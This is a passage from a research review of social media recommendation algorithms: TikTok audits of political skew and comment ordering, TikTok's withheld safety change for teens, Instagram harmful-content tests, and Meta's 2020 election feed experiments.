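*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) also found that accounts could develop political feeds, but not through watching alone. In a pilot, accounts that passively watched many partisan videos did not get clearly political feeds, possibly because an account that finishes every video gives no contrast between what it likes and what it doesn't. Yan and Wu then had accounts search for partisan channels, such as CNN or Fox News, and watch 50 videos a day for three days. Four of the accounts that eventually passed needed another day or two.

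The training worked for 17 of the 20 accounts. In the nine left-leaning accounts' feeds, 45% of recommended videos leaned left and 5% leaned right. For the eight right-leaning accounts, 41% leaned right and 6% left. Once TikTok had registered a partisan interest, then, videos from the account's own side outnumbered those from the other side by about seven to one or more. These averages leave out the three accounts that failed the check, so they somewhat overstate how reliably the training works.

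Yan and Wu mainly wanted to find out whether TikTok also personalises the comments under a video. They opened 65 videos about the 2024 election from politically neutral channels, using the 17 partisan accounts and five new ones with no history. TikTok showed every account nearly the same comments, but sometimes in a different order, so the researchers compared the order for pairs of accounts from different groups with the order for pairs from the same group. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that an account's group made no difference. The typical result was close to zero, but on more than a quarter of the videos it was above 0.25. The order differed most between left and right accounts on videos where one side dominated the comments.

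Whether the reordering favours a user's own side is much less certain. Yan and Wu found 14 videos with strong reordering, but on most of them nearly all the comments took one side, so changing their order could barely change the political balance. The other five were all from the public-affairs channel C-SPAN. On some of these, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top. For left-leaning comments, the results went in both directions. Yan and Wu compared ten positions on each of the five videos for both kinds of comment, a total of 100 tests, and at the usual threshold about five would look significant by chance. They call this part of their study exploratory.

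### Comparing TikTok with YouTube and Instagram

None of this shows that TikTok narrows feeds more than its rivals do, because that requires running the same test on each platform. *#BigTech @Minors* (Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison. It studied children and teenagers who give a false age when they sign up. The researchers created 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, divided them among 12 conditions, and recorded what each platform recommended at three points in April and May 2023. All three platforms quickly adjusted their recommendations without any request, so fast personalisation is not unique to TikTok.

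The experiment included ordinary posts and longer videos as well as short videos. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), a later analysis of the same data, counts 1,980 links each from Instagram and YouTube. Only 810 of the Instagram links and 996 of the YouTube links led to short videos. The rest led to ordinary posts or longer videos, which give a platform slower feedback.

In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues also used the same procedure on all three platforms. They set up accounts with stated ages of 13 or 18 and judged 3,000 videos for harm. Overall, the younger accounts encountered harmful videos more often and sooner. On YouTube, 15% of the videos that 13-year-olds saw while scrolling were harmful, compared with about 8% for 18-year-olds. These accounts expressed no interests while scrolling, so the result describes what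 a platform shows new users and doesn't measure how it reinforces their interests.

A study that Eltaher and colleagues cite looked at young men's interests, using ten accounts on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Anti-feminist, racist and similar material made up 61.5% of recommendations on YouTube Shorts, which is American-owned, and 34.7% on TikTok. Ten accounts are too few to support a general ranking of the two platforms.

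### The safety change that TikTok withheld

A feed full of videos about sadness or dieting is more worrying than one full of recipes, because one such video may be harmless but hundreds in a row may not be. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal set up more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok and found that viewing time alone was a strong signal to the algorithm. One account lingered on sad videos, and after 36 minutes, 93% of the videos it was shown were about sadness or depression, according to Tom's Guide's *TikTok just made a huge change to its For You feed*.

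TikTok responded that December in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021). It said it was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. Its existing rule against consecutive videos by the same creator could not stop a run of sad videos by different people. TikTok was also working on ways to detect feeds that had become mostly about loneliness or weight loss. These videos broke no rules, so the company was trying to spread them out rather than remove them.

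The announcement did not mention that some users would go without the change. This became public on 4 August 2026, when Bloomberg Businessweek described a confidential TikTok document from March 2023 that a court had sealed. TikTok had left the safeguard off for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, as a control group. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, the test lasted up to a year and was meant to show whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky". Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*, quotes the document as calling the decision "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the safeguard affected the number of people using the app each day.

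The control group included minors, among them Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York. TikTok's system selected him at random on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. TikTok's reviewers later examined the 7,563 videos he had viewed in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and that nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules. They wrote that the company's "filter bubble prevention strategies did not take effect on this user by design". His records alone can't show how different his feed would have been with the safeguard on, or how that would have affected him.

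Control groups are a normal part of testing, and leaving some people without the safeguard was one way to find out whether it worked, if TikTok didn't know. But TikTok had already switched it on for the other 90%, so it evidently considered the safeguard good enough for most people. The size of the control group also fits the stated interest in daily users. With 15 million people, TikTok could detect a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the share who open the app each day. A far smaller group would have been enough to test whether the safeguard broke up clusters of sad videos, and that group need not have included children.

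TikTok told Businessweek that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and expressed sympathy for bereaved families. It said it was still investing in detection systems and in teams that remove content that breaks its rules. That answer doesn't address the main problem, because most of the videos in this case followed the rules, and the harm that TikTok itself had described in 2021 came from repetition.

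On 19 August, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent 13 questions to TikTok and to the joint venture that now runs its US feed, with a deadline of 1 September (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked how effective the test had found the safeguard to be, which suggests that the result was not public. The result would be unusually valuable because the test, unlike any outside audit, was a randomised experiment on millions of real feeds, and it could show how far a single rule against repetition widens them. TikTok did not respond to Carville's request for comment on the letter.

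### Whether Instagram behaved differently

Instagram's best-documented case is that of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in 2017. The inquest heard that she had seen 2,100 posts about suicide, self-harm and depression on Instagram in her last six months, according to *Suicide and self-harm content still recommended at industrial scale* by the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in her memory. In 2022 the coroner found that harmful content on social media had played a "more than minimal" part in her death. An inquest does not decide legal liability, but this was an official finding, and it concerned an American company's platform.

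The charity, Molly Rose Foundation, later tested both Instagram and TikTok for *Pervasive-by-design* (2025). Researchers registered accounts as a 15-year-old British girl and used them to look up posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. In May and June 2025, they watched the videos that each platform's short-video feed then recommended. They judged 96% of 342 TikTok videos and 97% of 300 Instagram Reels likely to be harmful, particularly in large amounts. With samples of this size, a gap of one percentage point is too small to show a difference between the platforms.

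Both percentages are high partly because of the method. The accounts had already shown a strong interest, and the definition of harm included videos about hopelessness that might be harmless on their own. The Molly Rose Foundation also campaigns for stricter regulation and says that its accounts did not imitate a typical teenager. These limits matter less for comparing the platforms, because the foundation tested both in the same way. When new British rules required the platforms to let young users say that they disliked a recommendation, both also added a button for liking one, which the researchers could use to ask for more videos about despair.

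Evidence from US courts also covers both companies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) reports that internal documents show platforms closely tracked how their features might affect minors. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its optional reminders to take a break. Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026) reports that Meta and YouTube were found negligent in a 2026 trial over a woman's social media addiction and had to pay millions in damages. TikTok faces no comparable verdict because it has repeatedly settled rather than let a teenager's case reach a jury, according to The Next Web's *Two senators give TikTok until 1 September to explain its safety test*. That difference reflects legal strategy and is weak evidence of which company's feed was safer.

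None of this shows that Meta withheld a finished safeguard from a control group, so the two companies may not have acted identically. But the evidence does not suggest that Chinese ownership was the reason for TikTok's decision. The motive stated in the document is the number of people who open the app each day, a commercial concern that American platforms that sell advertising share.

Comparisons across more platforms don't split by the owner's country either. The Independent's *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online* (2025) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 young people, in which teenagers were twice as likely to meet "high risk" content on TikTok and X, an American platform, as on other major platforms. The design of the feed may matter more. In earlier tests for Molly Rose Foundation's *New research exposes tech giants' amplification of content promoting suicide and self-harm*,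 researchers received far more harmful recommendations on Reels, Instagram's TikTok-like video feed, than anywhere else on Instagram, although Meta owned all of it.

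## TikTok's recommendations in the 2024 US election

A feed that follows each user's interests can still treat the two parties differently. Yan and Wu's left-leaning and right-leaning accounts received nearly mirror-image feeds. But a much larger audit, which Ibrahim and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026, found that during the 2024 presidential campaign, accounts trained on Republican videos received more material favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts also received more attacks on their own party.

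### How the audit worked

Every week from 30 April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new TikTok accounts, each on its own Android phone. The accounts had invented names and ages between 22 and 24. Software gave each phone a false location in New York, Texas or Georgia, which represented Democratic, Republican and swing states respectively. In each state, three accounts started with Democratic videos and three with Republican ones. Another three in Georgia started with no political videos.

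To give each account a political leaning, the researchers played up to 50 recent videos from each of eight partisan channels, for a minute each. After a 24-hour pause, they switched to the For You feed and played ten videos an hour for the rest of the week. They played every recommended video for up to ten seconds, whatever its subject, so the account's activity there signalled no preference for either party. They then wiped the phones and repeated the process.

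Many runs failed because phones lost their connection or TikTok suspended the accounts. Of 567 runs, 323 produced enough data. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to keep only runs with at least 500 recommended videos, but lowered the minimum to 150 because the accounts got through fewer than expected. They also paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and counted the same number of videos for each.

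The 323 runs yielded 284,093 recommendations of 176,252 different videos. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro) classified the transcripts, and their majority label determined whether a video counted as political and whether it supported or attacked either party. Only 22.8% of the videos had an English transcript. Students watched a sample of the others and found fewer political videos, but these split between the parties in about the same proportions, which makes the missing transcripts less of a problem. The method still misses political content in Spanish and jokes that depend on the picture.

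### A skew of about 0.2

An account's score is the Republican-leaning share of its feed minus the Democratic-leaning share. The skew is the sum of a Democratic account's score and a Republican account's score. It is zero when the two feeds lean equally far in opposite directions, which they don't in this invented example.

| Of 100 political videos | Democratic account | Republican account |
|---|---|---|
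| Favour Democrats | 60 | 10 |
| Favour Republicans | 20 | 75 |
| Neutral | 20 | 15 |
| Score | −0.40 | +0.65 |

The scores add up to +0.25, a Republican skew. This is partly because the Republican account gets 15 more co-partisan videos than the Democratic account (75 versus 60), and partly because the Democratic account gets 10 more cross-partisan videos (20 versus 10).

In the real audit, Republican accounts received about 11.5% more co-partisan content, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more cross-partisan content. These figures appear to be percentage points, because together they come to 19, close to the overall skew of about 0.2 that Ibrahim and colleagues report. (The article describes the overall skew as one group's score minus the other's, but subtraction would give a large number even for mirror-image feeds.)

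In all three states, Republican accounts received more content favouring their own party than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts still saw more videos favouring Democrats than favouring Republicans. As the election approached, both groups saw more content from their own side, even though the training channels stayed the same. The increase was larger for Republican accounts.

### Attacks on Democrats

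Cross-partisan videos can praise the other party or attack the user's own. Almost all of the difference between the two groups came from attacks.

| Cross-partisan videos | Rate for Democratic accounts | Rate for Republican accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Attacks on the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |

The gap is 0.6 points for praise and 8.4 points for attacks. For both parties, attacks were also more common than praise among the videos that favoured an account's own side.

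The partisan mix also varied by topic, according to an earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025). Among the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, 56.9% of those about the Gaza conflict and 58.9% of those about foreign policy in general were Republican-aligned. Republican accounts saw the highest share of opposing videos on abortion, but only 25% of the partisan videos on that topic were Democratic-aligned.

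The Gaza figure points to a weakness in the labels. The language models could classify a video as pro- or anti-Democratic, pro- or anti-Republican, or neutral. A left-wing creator's video condemning Joe Biden over Gaza would therefore count as anti-Democratic, and so as Republican-aligned, even if the creator despised Republicans. A young Democrat might see the same video as an argument within her own camp. Because the labels don't distinguish such criticism from Republican attacks, some of the cross-partisan gap may be dissent on the left. This explanation is less likely for videos about crime and immigration, where Democratic accounts also saw many opposing videos.

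### Whether popularity explains the skew

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain this skew by simulating feeds that chose videos by popularity alone. For each week, they drew a random sample the size of a real feed from the videos their accounts had seen so far. A video's chance of selection depended on a public count such as its likes. For example, if the pool held one Republican video with 300 likes and one Democratic video with 100, the simulated feed would pick the Republican one about three times in four. They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the samples' partisan balance.

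They did this with 16 measures, including comments, shares, followers and combinations of several counts. Each measure had three versions, one that ignored a video's age and two that favoured recent videos, for a total of 48 models. (The *Nature* article also gives the number as 39 when describing its methods.) The real skew was well above every model's prediction, and many models predicted a Democratic lean.

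Republicans did not dominate the supply of videos on every measure either. In the 2025 version, Ibrahim and colleagues compared the 50 most-followed channels on each side. The Republican channels had more followers in total (87.3 million against 66.8 million), but the Democratic channels had posted far more videos and received more likes (2.6 billion against 1.78 billion).

These results make general popularity an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out engagement ranking. TikTok predicts how a particular user will respond, whereas the models used engagement totals across all users. For example, young Democrats might watch attacks on their own party to the end, out of anger or worry, while young Republicans might swipe past attacks on theirs. A system trained on viewing time would then learn to show Democrats more of these attacks, and the public like counts might not show why.

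Ibrahim and colleagues checked the comments for signs that Democrats were unusually drawn to Republican videos. If they were, they would be expected to comment more on those videos. Republican-aligned comments made up 12.9% of those on Democratic-aligned videos, while Democratic-aligned comments made up 8.5% of those on Republican-aligned videos. This difference is the opposite of what would be expected if Democrats were more drawn to the other side's videos, and it is small enough to be chance. But comment counts miss people who watch an attack without commenting, and TikTok does not publish viewing times.

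The researchers also calculated that, to explain the result, a hidden measure of engagement would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as the best combination of public counts did. That would be hard for another measure of overall popularity to meet. The calculation is less convincing if Democrats and Republicans respond differently to the same videos, because an average across all users could hide the difference.

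Dolan (2026), in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, quotes Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, as saying that differences in how people engage with the content can't explain the results. The *Nature* article makes a narrower claim that covers only engagement outsiders can observe.

### Whether hostile videos earn more engagement

People react to attacks, which is one reason to expect them in a feed. Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, measured this for 51,680 political videos posted between January and early November 2024. They started with people who had posted about the election, collected the videos those people liked, added the creators of those videos and repeated the process. They then used an automated tool, Perspective, to score the transcripts for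 toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to make someone leave a discussion.

Toxic videos had 2.3% more interactions (likes, comments and shares) than videos without toxic language, after accounting for views, creator, music and day of posting. The difference is statistically clear but small, equal to about 16 extra interactions on a video with 700. For toxic videos about elections the difference was 1.3%, and for those about immigration it was 3.5%, although the immigration estimate is also consistent with no effect. Partisanship was much more strongly associated with engagement. The median partisan video had about 2.2 times the views and interactions of the median non-partisan one.

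Since Biswas and colleagues held views constant, their 2.3% figure measures how people responded to a video once they saw it, not how often TikTok recommended toxic videos. Ranking by likes and comments would slightly favour toxic videos, whichever party they attacked. In this sample, toxic Democratic-leaning videos did marginally better than toxic Republican-leaning ones, though the difference could be chance. Ibrahim and colleagues found that attack videos had more total views and likes than supportive ones, but roughly the same engagement per view. Hostility may help explain why both groups saw so many attacks, but it does little to explain why the Democratic accounts saw so many more attacks on their own side.

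In the toxicity study, the median Republican-leaning video had 4,428 views and the median Democratic-leaning one had 4,359, a difference of less than 2%. The gap would probably be wider if TikTok had given Republican videos a large advantage with all users. But total views can hide a skew among particular users, such as young people with new accounts.

### Whether the training was equal

Ibrahim and colleagues compared Democratic and Republican accounts trained on videos from channels paired by followers and likes. But eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels belonged mostly to independent creators, such as podcast hosts. This weakens the comparison because the accounts differed in the type of video they watched as well as in party. If TikTok has many more videos that resemble the podcasts, it can find more matches for the Republican accounts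 even if its ranking ignores party.

Some of the checks count against this explanation. Nearly the same share of comments supported the video's own party in both sets of training videos (60.2% and 59.9%), so the office holders do not seem to have attracted a more divided audience. The Republican training videos included somewhat more attacks, but the share of attacks an account saw in training did not predict the share it was later recommended. Republican accounts also watched fewer training videos on average, because some of their channels had posted fewer than 50. None of these checks tests whether TikTok groups users by the type of creator they watch. A direct test would be to train both sides on independent creators.

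Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts were also only a week old, and they watched every recommended video for the same few seconds. Yan and Wu's accounts and those of Pecher and colleagues gave TikTok clearer signals by searching for partisan channels or liking matching videos, and they got roughly equal reinforcement on the left and right. But both studies used far fewer accounts, and Pecher and colleagues ran theirs after the election. A skew might therefore show up mainly when TikTok has little feedback from the user and has to rely on guesses about what similar people watch. If so, it could shrink as a real user trains the feed, but it could also grow if the early recommendations shape what the user comes to watch.

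### Other evidence from the campaign

Tomkins, Ge and Rothschild (2025) ran about 200 fake TikTok accounts for *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok*, each logging on for half an hour twice a day. They counted the campaign posts that appeared in the accounts' feeds and those they found only by visiting the campaigns' pages. The feeds showed 214 of 523 posts from Donald Trump's side (41%) and 304 of 1,095 from Kamala Harris's (28%). A Trump post was therefore more likely to reach the accounts, but they saw more Harris posts overall because her side posted about twice as many.

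For the candidates' own videos, popularity is a reasonable explanation. McSweeney (2026), in *TikToking To Voters?*, analysed 680 campaign videos and found that Trump's consistently received more engagement than Harris's. Trump's videos also reached more opponents. In the 2025 version of their audit, Ibrahim and colleagues report that 27% of the appearances of Trump's videos were in Democratic accounts' feeds, compared with 15% for Harris's videos in Republican accounts' feeds. However, engagement isn't an independent measure of appeal, because a video that TikTok recommends widely has more chances to collect likes.

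Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) also ran about 200 accounts around the election, and report in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* that the app rarely showed them news or politics. Even accounts that engaged only with those subjects averaged 1.6 political videos and fewer than 0.3 news videos per session. At that rate, a gap of 11.5 percentage points would amount to about one extra co-partisan video every five or six sessions. This is a rough calculation, since it combines two studies that trained their accounts differently. Pecher and colleagues' politics accounts, by contrast, had mostly political feeds. The same skew would therefore mean far more extra co-partisan videos for a political enthusiast than for someone who watches a little of everything.

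Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. NYU's *What’s in your TikTok feed?* reports on a Washington Post analysis of 2024 viewing histories, in which men were 12.5% more likely to see Trump videos and women saw more about Harris. Damon McCoy, whose project supplied the data, said it was an open question how much of the difference came from algorithms rather than from what people wanted.

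Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users about how their feeds had changed since March 2024. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content favouring their own party, by about 1.4 points on an 11-point scale. That fits the audit, but the questions covered "the past 12 months", which included Trump's victory. Republicans could be expected to see more cheerful political videos after winning, regardless of what the algorithm did. The sample was also 55% Republican and highly educated.

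### Effects on opinions

Neither the audits nor the survey measured whether the videos changed anyone's mind. Measuring that would take a randomised experiment on TikTok's feed, like the one Piccardi and colleagues ran on X. Experiments with single videos address a narrower question, because the researchers choose what people watch.

*A policy-focused TikTok improved opinions of Kamala Harris* (Petrova, 2026) describes one such experiment, in which a traditional video about policy improved people's opinion of Harris. Trendier campaign clips did not, although they did encourage sharing. This suggests that the videos people share are not always the ones that persuade them. McSweeney also found that policy videos received less engagement than other campaign videos. If both findings hold more widely, engagement ranking would tend to promote the campaign clips that persuade least, and counting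 partisan videos would be a poor way to estimate their effect on voters.

That experiment concerned favourability towards one candidate and did not test whether a month of attacks on Democrats makes Democrats colder towards Republicans, more critical of their own party or tired of politics. The skew could plausibly have any of these effects, and they would move a measure of affective polarisation in different directions. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an early field experiment on TikTok's political influencers and young adults as a step towards linking what people see with how they respond.

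### Whether the owner was responsible

The researchers acknowledge in *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* that they found no sign that anyone at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, acted to help Trump win. The Republican skew may still raise that suspicion, because the company had a possible motive. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but he opposed a ban during the 2024 campaign, while Congress passed the law that required a sale. A motive is weak evidence without some sign that anyone acted on it. Zaki told Dolan that the study documents "a pattern in outcomes, not intent".

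The timing of the skew doesn't show whether ByteDance introduced it. Ibrahim and colleagues began collecting data on 30 April 2024, after Congress had passed the law, so they had no earlier measurement for comparison. The overall skew then stayed fairly stable until November. This is evidence against someone introducing a tilt in the middle of the campaign, but ByteDance could have introduced one before the audit started. A lasting feature of the ranking, the audience or the supply of videos could also explain a stable skew.

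American-owned platforms can also have partisan skews. The same laboratory reported in 2023 that YouTube's political recommendations in the United States leaned left, and other researchers have found that X's algorithmic feed favours conservative content. A skew alone is therefore poor evidence of foreign control. Internal instructions or a clear shift after a change of owner would be much stronger evidence.

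Repeating the audit after the January 2026 sale could provide part of that evidence, but would be difficult. TikTok stepped up its detection of fake accounts after 11 November 2024, which ended the data collection. Ibrahim and Girmay's 2026 test for suppressed content used public view counts instead, which can't show whether a video went mainly to Democrats or Republicans.

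## Facebook and Instagram in 2020: feeds changed by experiment

During the 2020 presidential election, seventeen academics worked with researchers at Meta (then called Facebook) on the kind of experiment that is missing for TikTok. They changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users, and surveyed them about politics before and after the vote. They planned 16 papers, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. The first four appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, and others followed as late as July 2026.

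These studies found that changing a feed greatly alters what people see but has very little effect on their opinions, and this set the expectations for later research. Their results all come from the algorithms of autumn 2020, which Meta has since changed, most recently with its 2025 policy on political content.

### A chronological feed for three months

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, randomly assigned volunteers on each platform to keep their usual feed or receive a chronological one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active while there. Some spent more time on rival platforms instead. Prithvi Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports increases of 36% on TikTok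 (about 2.2 hours over the study) and 20% on YouTube (about 5.6 hours).

On both platforms, the chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. Facebook's ranking had apparently been showing users less content from untrustworthy sources but more uncivil content.

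After up to three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, political knowledge or issue polarisation (how far the parties' supporters disagree on policy). A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. They saw less political news, but their polarisation did not measurably change.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

A direct way to test the echo-chamber theory is to show people less content from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how much of this content people were seeing. Facebook's software gave every user a predicted political score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each Page or group received the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative,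 and the rest as neither.

About 231 million American adults used Facebook each month. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. One user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. These figures classify posts by the politics of the source, whatever the subject, so a conservative uncle's fishing photos count as like-minded content for his conservative niece. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was about politics.

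Nyhan and colleagues recruited 23,377 users. For three months, they ranked everything from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of half of these users. The table compares the resulting Facebook feeds with those in the chronological experiment.

| Source of posts | Usual feed | Chronological feed | Like-minded sources pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
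| Neither | 25.6% | 33.2% | 35.9% |

Turning off the ranking did not change the ratio of like-minded posts to posts from the other side, which stayed at about 2.6 to 1. The algorithm had favoured partisan sources on both sides over those in the middle. Most of the imbalance came from the friends, Pages and groups people were already connected to.

Pushing like-minded sources down changed that ratio to about 1.3 to 1. On a typical day, participants saw 92 posts from like-minded sources instead of 143. They also became more likely to like, share or comment on the like-minded posts that remained. Yet Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of the eight sets of attitudes they had chosen in advance, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None of their 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as strong partisans or people with little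 digital literacy, showed a significant effect.

If about 7% of the 51 missing posts were political, participants saw only about four fewer political posts a day from their own side. Piccardi and colleagues, who did find an effect in their study of X, specifically targeted hostile political posts. The two results are compatible if hostility matters more than how often people hear from their own side.

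### Whether ranking separates liberals and conservatives

Political news was much more divided than the feed as a whole. González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), whose study Iyer summarises, tracked links to political news among 208 million American Facebook users from September 2020 to the end of January 2021. They measured segregation on an index that runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives see the same sources, to 1, when they share none, and found a value of about 0.35. The index is a difference between audiences. It would be 0.35 if the websites conservatives saw had audiences that were 60% conservative on average, and the websites liberals saw had audiences that were 25% conservative.

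Far more websites and stories had almost entirely conservative audiences than almost entirely liberal ones, and most misinformation circulated among conservatives. Posts from pages and groups had more politically segregated audiences than posts from friends.

The researchers also compared the stories users could have seen, given their connections, with the stories the ranking showed them. Segregation was higher among the stories shown, which suggested that the algorithm was adding to it. Messing (2023), a former Facebook researcher, disputes this in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, pointing out that the increase appears when the analysis groups stories by website but disappears when it treats each story separately.

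The difference arises because sites such as YouTube host material for both sides. Suppose only liberals see one YouTube video and only conservatives see another. The two videos have completely separate audiences, but YouTube as a whole has a mixed audience. If the ranking shows fewer YouTube links and more links to partisan websites, segregation by website rises even though each story's audience is as one-sided as before.

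Messing's argument is stronger. González-Bailón and colleagues warn that counting by website understates segregation. The story-level data show even deeper division, but little sign that the ranking caused it. They don't rule out an effect from Facebook's other algorithms, though. The software that suggests friends, Pages and groups helps determine which stories a user could see in the first place, and neither analysis isolates its effect.

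### Leaving the platforms before the election

Another group of participants left the platforms altogether. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who normally used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% of these users to stay off it for the six weeks before election day, and $25 to the rest to stay off for the first week only. The comparison therefore covers the last five weeks of the campaign. Most people complied, and on a typical day only 15 to 20% of the $150 group used the platform.

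People who left Facebook spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps, such as YouTube and Twitter, and about one more minute on news apps. They posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, but were about as likely to vote. They also knew less about recent news, and the difference was nearly a fifth of the gap between people with and without college degrees. There was weaker evidence that they became better at recognising false stories. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a deactivation study during the 2022 French presidential election, also found that people who left Facebook knew less about the news.

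The most politically sensitive result is that leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump by an amount equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Biden. An effect of that size could matter in a close election, but it narrowly missed the significance threshold that Allcott and colleagues had set in advance. People's opinions of Trump also hardly changed, which is a reason to doubt the effect. If it is real, Facebook may have persuaded some voters without driving the parties' supporters further apart.

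### What a precisely estimated null means

Researchers on the project describe many of their results as precisely estimated nulls. A null result is one that researchers can't distinguish from no effect. It can come from a study that was too small to detect an effect, but a precisely estimated null comes from a study large enough to show that any effect must be small.

The project measures effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. If the gap between people's ratings of the two parties had a standard deviation of 30 degrees, 0.03 standard deviations would be about one degree.

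Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarisation by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −0.062 to just below zero, so the experiment rules out a reduction of more than 0.062. A study with 100 people in each group could have produced the same estimate with an interval from about −0.31 to +0.25, and so could not have ruled out a much larger reduction or an increase.

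The reduction was not significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for testing eight main outcomes on each platform. Without that correction it would have counted as significant, because the interval just excludes zero. The experiment doesn't prove that the effect is zero, and a small reduction remains the best single guess.

Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite. If the 0.031 reduction is real, five weeks without Facebook would undo about 18 months of that growth. They call the reduction small relative to the long-term trend, which is true over four decades, but it is a fair amount for five weeks.

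An experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists before the 2018 midterms found that leaving Facebook for four weeks reduced polarisation on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The 2020 experiment, with a sample more than ten times as large, rules out an effect of even 0.04. The results may differ because the presidential campaign outweighed Facebook's influence, or because of the choice of issues. Messing adds that the 2018 study's overall polarisation index included how much news people saw from their own side, and that the overall result is no longer significant without it.

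Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction from reducing like-minded content. Seven of their eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. The eighth, 0.056, was less precise and suggested slightly more partisan voting among people who saw less from their own side, the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts.

Two follow-ups from 2026 tested narrower kinds of content and also found no effects. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed every political advertisement from some users' feeds for six weeks. They ruled out effects on polarisation larger than 0.043 standard deviations. Campaigns had aimed most of their presidential advertisements at their own supporters, often to raise money, so the advertisements may have reached few people whose views they could change.

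Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%. This had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had been seeing a lot of content from these sources. Most users saw little of it to begin with. It made up only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). However, a separate paper listed in CSMaP's *US 2020 Election Study* found that networks of accounts with false identities reached at least 37 million Facebook users during the 2020 elections.

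### Meta's emergency changes to the ranking

The most damaging criticism of the chronological experiment is that Meta changed the usual feed while it was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. The comparison group therefore had an unusually cautious feed for part of the study.

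Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100. If the emergency changes caused a 24% cut in the algorithmic feed, undoing it would raise the 59 to about 78. By this rough calculation, the algorithm would still reduce untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%.

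This calculation probably overstates the correction, because the experiment began almost six weeks before election day and most of the drop came after it. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. *Science* published the criticism as a letter in September 2024. In an accompanying editorial, the journal said that Meta's measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

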